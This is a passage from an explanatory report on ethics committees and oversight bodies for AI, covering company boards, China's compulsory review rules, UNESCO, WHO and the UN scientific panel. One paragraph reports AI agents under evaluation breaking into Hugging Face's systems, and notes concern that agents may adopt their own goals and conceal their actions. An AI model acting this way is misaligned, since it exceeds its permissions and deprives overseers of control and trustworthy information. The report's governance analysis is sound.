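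Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, and 58 percent of those who answered said that the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, though some only if they had to. These are encouraging results for a compulsory review, but the survey was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the main figure runs from 37 to 77 percent. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 projects replied. If the review had influenced none of the others, the share would fall to about

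0.58 × 23/35 ≈ 38 percent.

The researchers were also judging their own behaviour, and may have wanted to seem responsible. Of the 16 interviewed, only four could name a specific change. One had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later. The survey had no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues also mention that a few people had applied for the grants because of the review, so the participants may have cared about ethics more than most researchers.

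None of this measures whether the projects did less harm. That would be hard to measure, because the harm might come years later from a company that copied the research. A more practical test would be to send the same proposals to two panels and see whether they raised the same concerns. Bernstein and colleagues suggest studying this kind of consistency.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million of funding. The panel poses little threat to academic freedom because researchers can look for money elsewhere, but this also limits its power. Frontier developers pay for their own research and never apply for such grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies find a similar point of control, such as permission to hire staff. For a frontier developer, controlling access to computing power would probably work better.

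### Boards inside AI companies

A company that sets up an ethics board has to decide what the board may do, who sits on it and whether its decisions are binding. A board of employees can learn what the company is doing from colleagues, but managers can dismiss its members or close it. An outside board is more independent, but depends on the company for most of its information. If the company also pays the board's members directly, it can threaten to stop paying them. Meta reduces this problem by funding its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance.

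The legal form matters most when the board and the company disagree. If the company has only signed a contract to follow the board's decisions, a court will often make it pay compensation for a breach but not force it to obey. Rights attached to shares or written into the company's charter are easier to enforce. Procedural rules can also be important. For instance, a board that can meet only when the company invites it can't respond to an emergency.

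| Body | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Outside experts | Advice |
| Axon's ethics board (until 2022) | Outside experts | Advice |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Employees | Recommends whether a project should continue |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outsiders, paid through a trust | Binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram |
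| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside trustees | Elects some of the company's directors |

Google announced an AI ethics council in March 2019 and closed it about a week later, before it had reviewed anything. Employees had objected to the appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. The appointment of a member who ran a drone company was also contentious, and another member resigned in protest. Choosing only uncontroversial members might have saved the council, but a council meant to represent society will probably include people some employees dislike.

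Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success at first. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a mass shooting at a school in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, without consulting the board on this much larger plan. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

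The board at Axon had no more legal power than the ethics committee in Zurich. Its members could embarrass the company by resigning, which seems to have worked, but they could do this only once, whereas an IRB can reject one study and still review the next.

Newer bodies at the AI laboratories vary widely. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed eight outside experts to advise it on how AI affects users' well-being, but said it would still make the decisions itself. Google DeepMind has a separate council of employees for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that many company committees keep their procedures and decisions secret and make outside experts sign strict confidentiality agreements, so the public can hardly judge whether they ever refuse anything.

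OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having an IRB's veto. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, the committee can require safety measures and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. But its members are OpenAI directors, whereas an IRB must have at least one member from outside the institution.

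Anthropic chose a less direct method, a trust that holds a special class of shares designed to let its trustees elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to balance its profits against the public interest. Their power to elect directors gives them more lasting influence than advisers have, but they do not review individual models. If the directors approved a dangerous release, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, but probably only after the model was already in use.

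## National and international ethics committees

Committees in universities and companies usually judge the work of one institution. A national or international committee could advise governments, review particular projects, or set the rules that local committees apply. In medicine, a national bioethics council may advise parliament on whether to allow embryo research, while a hospital's committee decides whether a particular study can begin. Only a committee that reviews projects needs the power to refuse permission, and few bodies that deal with AI have it.

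| Body | Main job | Can it refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|
| France's digital ethics committee | Advises the government | No |
| German Ethics Council | Advises parliament and the government | No |
| Singapore's AI advisory council | Advises the government | No |
| China's national science ethics committee | Advises ministries and guides local committees | No |
| China's local committees and expert panels | Review projects | Yes |
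| UNESCO's ethics committees | Advise and help to draft standards | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses evidence for governments | No |
| WHO genome-editing committee (2018–2021) | Advised on standards for research | No |

### Councils that advise governments

In 1983 France founded the world's first national bioethics committee. France added a pilot committee for digital technology in 2019 and replaced it with a permanent one in 2024. The pilot committee published an opinion on chatbots in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It discussed "deadbots", which imitate someone who has died. It also wanted users to know when they were talking to a machine, and it called for research on the long-term effects. This was good foresight, since the large trials of chatbots and loneliness came several years later, but no developer had to follow the committee's advice.

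The German Ethics Council has 26 members. Parliament proposes half of them and the government the other half, but members may not sit in either. In March 2023 the council published a long opinion on humans and machines. Its main test was whether handing a task to a machine would increase or reduce people's ability to act and take responsibility. A program that helps a doctor read scans could pass, for instance, but not if doctors came to rely on it so heavily that they could no longer spot its mistakes. The council applied this test to medicine, schools, public debate and public administration, but said little about catastrophic risk.

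Singapore set up an advisory council on the ethical use of AI in 2018, with a former attorney-general as chair and members from companies including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. These members know the technology well but have an interest in light regulation. Singapore has mostly relied on voluntary guidance.

### Compulsory review in China

China's rules are much stricter, partly because of a scandal in medicine. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 China established a national ethics committee for science and technology. According to *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, the committee has subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI, and the first two have issued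 guidelines on subjects such as genome editing.

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) made review compulsory for many AI projects from December 2023. Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive work on AI must set up a committee of at least seven people, including experts in ethics and law, and members from other institutions.

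These committees review more kinds of work than American IRBs do. They review projects that have no human participants but may endanger health, the environment or public order. They also review technology development as well as research, so a company can't avoid review by describing an experiment as product development.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to develop a hospital tool that decides, without a doctor's approval, which patients need help first. The project leader sends the company's ethics committee a project plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, and any decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present. The project must have scientific and social value, and its risks must be reasonable given its benefits. After approving the project, the committee checks on it at least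 once a year and can suspend or end it.

This project would also need a second review, because it is on a list of seven especially sensitive activities. Four are in biology and medicine, such as altering the genes of human embryos. The other three concern AI:

- human–machine "fusion" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer people's views of society
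- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

For the second review, a ministry or provincial government convenes at least five outside experts, and two-thirds of them must agree on an opinion. The company's committee bases its final decision on that opinion. Once a listed project is under way, the committee checks on it every six months.

The Measures do not define a "fusion" system. The term might cover only devices connected to the body, in which case a companion chatbot could fall outside the first category even if its users became deeply dependent on it. The chatbot might still fall into the second category if it could influence public opinion.

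### China's rules for AI alone

In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other agencies issued separate rules for AI, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reproduces in an unofficial translation. Applicants must describe the algorithms, the data, the testing methods and the expected users. Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, control and reliability, transparency, accountability, and privacy. The rules don't mention the risk of AI helping people make weapons. The requirement that users can control a system might cover a model escaping human control, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

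Geopolitechs compares this system to the regulation of medicines, because reviewers can refuse a project at the start and stop it later. The comparison is fair for the procedure, but a Chinese AI company has to persuade its own committee with a plan, rather than a public agency with trial results as a drug company does. A company that is refused has three working days to appeal to the same reviewers.

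Many chatbots may also avoid the second review. A project can skip it if the developer already needs another official approval or filing that takes ethics into account, and generative AI services offered to the public may qualify. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says in its official explanation of the rules, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), that this exception eases the burden on companies. The exception does avoid duplicate work, but the tests for filing reveal little about emotional dependence. The ethics rules are more useful for models that a company never offers to the public, which the filing system exempts.

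### How far Chinese institutions comply

Institutions may not follow a rule just because it exists. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) reports a survey of 313 Chinese institutions from May to July 2024, about half a year after the first Measures took effect.

| Institution | Number surveyed | Had an ethics committee | Committee had fewer than seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 53 | 0 |
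| Universities | 99 | 86 | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 17 | 13 |

Only 4 of the 89 companies had a committee of the required size. The committees also had few ethicists or lawyers, and Xia and colleagues found no established way for the public to take part.

These figures are only indirect evidence about AI. The researchers sent the survey to institutions that had received national grants for biomedical research, so most of the companies were probably not AI developers. Some may not have needed a committee, and under the Measures, others could use another institution's committee. The survey also predates the rules for AI. Still, if companies in a field with a long tradition of ethics review had so few proper committees, software companies probably did not do much better at the time.

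Companies now have a stronger reason to comply. According to Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, a working ethics committee has become an important criterion for registering an algorithm. This might lead companies to set up serious committees or ones that exist mainly to satisfy the registrar.

Even in medicine, the independence of ethics committees is a problem. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* points out that a hospital's committee depends on the hospital for its daily operations, and recommends regional review centres. The 2026 rules allow similar centres for AI, and forbid a centre from doing both the first and the second review of the same project. But a company can choose which centre does the first review, and a centre that wants customers may hesitate to reject their projects, as with the commercial IRB that approved a fictitious surgical gel.

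The government is still building much of this system. In May 2026 it began a pilot programme in several provinces to set up committees and centres. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence as one of the risks that prompted the programme. In August, a research arm of the industry ministry was preparing to open its own centre, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). Institutions must send annual reports to a national platform, but there seem to be no public figures on how many AI projects reviewers have refused.

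China is also producing more guidance for local committees. The science ministry issued ethical guidelines for intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. Robots must carry clear markings and must not pass for human, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Developers of robots for children, old people or disabled people should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. A national ethics society, founded three days earlier, will advise on such matters and work on standards, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

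### UNESCO and the World Health Organization

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has had an International Bioethics Committee since 1993 and a commission on the ethics of science and technology since 1998. Both consist of independent experts. In November 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They recommended that governments assess the ethical effects of AI systems and that nobody use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. They also recommended that people be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine, and to refuse to deal with one.

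The Recommendation gives governments a common text to work from, but it isn't a treaty, and UNESCO can't penalise a country that ignores it. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a more encouraging precedent. After the He Jiankui case, it formed an 18-member committee on human genome editing, co-chaired by Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA. In 2019 the committee said it would be irresponsible at that time for anyone to use heritable genome editing in patients, and the WHO's director-general asked regulators in all countries not to allow it. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos, Russia's health ministry called the plans premature and supported the WHO's position.

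The committee could not have stopped Rebrikov, but it gave a national regulator a clear reason to say no. In its final recommendations in 2021, it called for an international registry of research and a way to report unsafe or illegal work.

AI would be a harder case than heritable genome editing, which few patients need because other methods can usually prevent the same diseases. No large industry depends on it either, so governments gave up little by following the WHO's advice. They would give up much more by forbidding a profitable AI model, especially if they expected a rival country to allow it.

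### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite American opposition. The panel assesses evidence but does not regulate, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*. Governments discuss how to respond to that evidence at a separate Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027.

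The panel published its first report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs and a pioneer of modern AI, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

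In September the panel examined an accident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. The panel blamed poor security but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but neither did it treat the uncertainty as a sign that people would stay in control.

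Some critics doubt that such a panel can be neutral. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which makes it easier for those people to avoid blame. This criticism of the definition is reasonable, though the report says elsewhere that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment.

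### Proposals for an agency with real power

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries would get help with beneficial uses of AI and in return accept limits on weapons and on systems nobody could control or contain. The agency would set standards and help check compliance, but governments would do most of the enforcement.

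In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested something closer to premarket approval. They wanted an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The following month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he liked the idea of an agency modelled on the IAEA. In 2024 a UN advisory body made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries, but it did not recommend such an agency. It thought governments might need one later if the risks grew.

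The IAEA's record shows how much such an agency would depend on governments. Its inspectors can measure uranium and report a violation to the UN Security Council, but they cannot force a country to stop. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. AI inspectors would also have to track chips and computer files, and files are much easier to hide than uranium.

*Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (Gervais, 2021) notes that the law can control AI only through people, especially those who make and use it. An international agency would therefore need the cooperation of the countries where the leading developers work, above all the United States and China. Neither seems ready to accept a foreign veto. The United States opposed even the appointment of an advisory panel. China released an action plan on international AI ethics in July 2026, but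 *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (Xinhua, 2026) says the plan asks countries to act according to their own national conditions.

### What committees can add

A public committee such as the UN panel is more independent than the four groups that assess OpenAI's models, because OpenAI chose those groups but not the panel. However, the panel has no right to see OpenAI's internal evidence. A law could give a public committee both independence and access to such evidence.

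Committees are also useful where no measurement can settle a question. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. There were some biological reasons for the limit, but no experiment could show that research was acceptable on day 13 and wrong on day 15. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990 and created an authority to license the research. Similarly, scientists might one day estimate the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, but someone would still have to decide how large a chance is acceptable.

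A committee can also represent people outside the industry. Patients, teachers or parents might notice harms that engineers overlook. This depends on who sits on the committee, and the Chinese survey suggests that a legal requirement for a varied membership does not guarantee one.

### Slowness and ignorance

One objection to ethics committees is that they are slow. In China, a listed project may wait 30 days for the first review and another 30 for the second, while Google released four models in seven weeks. The Chinese rules also have an emergency procedure that normally takes no more than 72 hours. Reviewing a project before development begins would cause less delay than reviewing each finished model, but the committee would know less about what the model can do. The UN panel's brief shows that even an international body can respond to an accident within a few months, though that would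 be too slow to contain one.

Committees may also misjudge a new technology. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, recalls that a British royal commission studied the dangers of cars in 1906 and thought the main one was dust. He uses the example to explain the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described in 1980. People can control a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms. By the time they do, control has become slow and expensive.

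Adding technical experts would help with dangers that specialists already understand, but such experts would not have warned the commissioners of 1906 about climate change. Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible and reversible. A committee could do this by approving a project for six months at a time, although this would not help once a model's weights had been released or a catastrophe had occurred.

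### Disagreement between cultures

Different cultures may also disagree about what is ethical. Chesterman finds that nearly all sets of AI principles written since 2018 include the same six themes, among them human control, safety and privacy. But principles this general are easy to agree on. In the early 2000s almost every government opposed cloning babies, yet the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty against it, because some countries also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, which 34 countries voted against.

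On AI, countries are likely to disagree most about speech, privacy and relationships with machines, where they can have different rules without endangering one another. Although no culture favours human extinction, governments may also disagree about how much risk to accept for faster medical progress or military advantage.

### Committees instead of laws

Critics also suspect governments and companies of setting up ethics committees to avoid legislation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published guidelines in 2019. He complained that industry dominated the group and that the group had removed the "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed. He called the result "ethics washing".

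This is a serious danger when no action follows the committee's advice. In Europe, legislation did follow. Chesterman describes the guidelines as a precursor to the AI Act, which bans several uses of AI outright. Britain took six years to turn Warnock's recommendations into law. A committee can help prepare legislation, but a government can also use it as an excuse to delay. A deadline for the government to reply to each recommendation would make that excuse harder to use.

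### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Even a fast and well-informed committee would have doubtful authority to accept a small risk of extinction on behalf of humanity, because it could not obtain the consent of eight billion people. Chesterman argues that the legitimacy of some public decisions depends on the process as well as the result, and that publicly accountable officials should make them. He makes this argument against leaving such decisions to machines, but it also applies to a committee of unelected experts.

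Defenders of committees can reply that company executives now make these decisions with even less authority. In remarks published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Bengio complains that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely determine how fast AI develops and in what direction. A committee that has to publish its reasons would be an improvement. But this mainly supports taking the decisions away from companies, and elected governments could make them instead.

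It would be better if experts estimated the risk, a committee explained the choices, and elected politicians decided. Ordinary citizens could take part too. After France's bioethics committee published an opinion on assisted dying in 2022, 184 randomly chosen citizens debated the question for several months, and about three-quarters favoured allowing it in some form. A similar assembly could consider how much risk from AI is acceptable.

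A national ethics committee would represent only one country. If France approved a model that might kill everyone, people in Kenya would bear the same risk without a say. This is the best argument for an international decision, but some of the governments making that decision would not represent their own citizens, and none could consult future generations.
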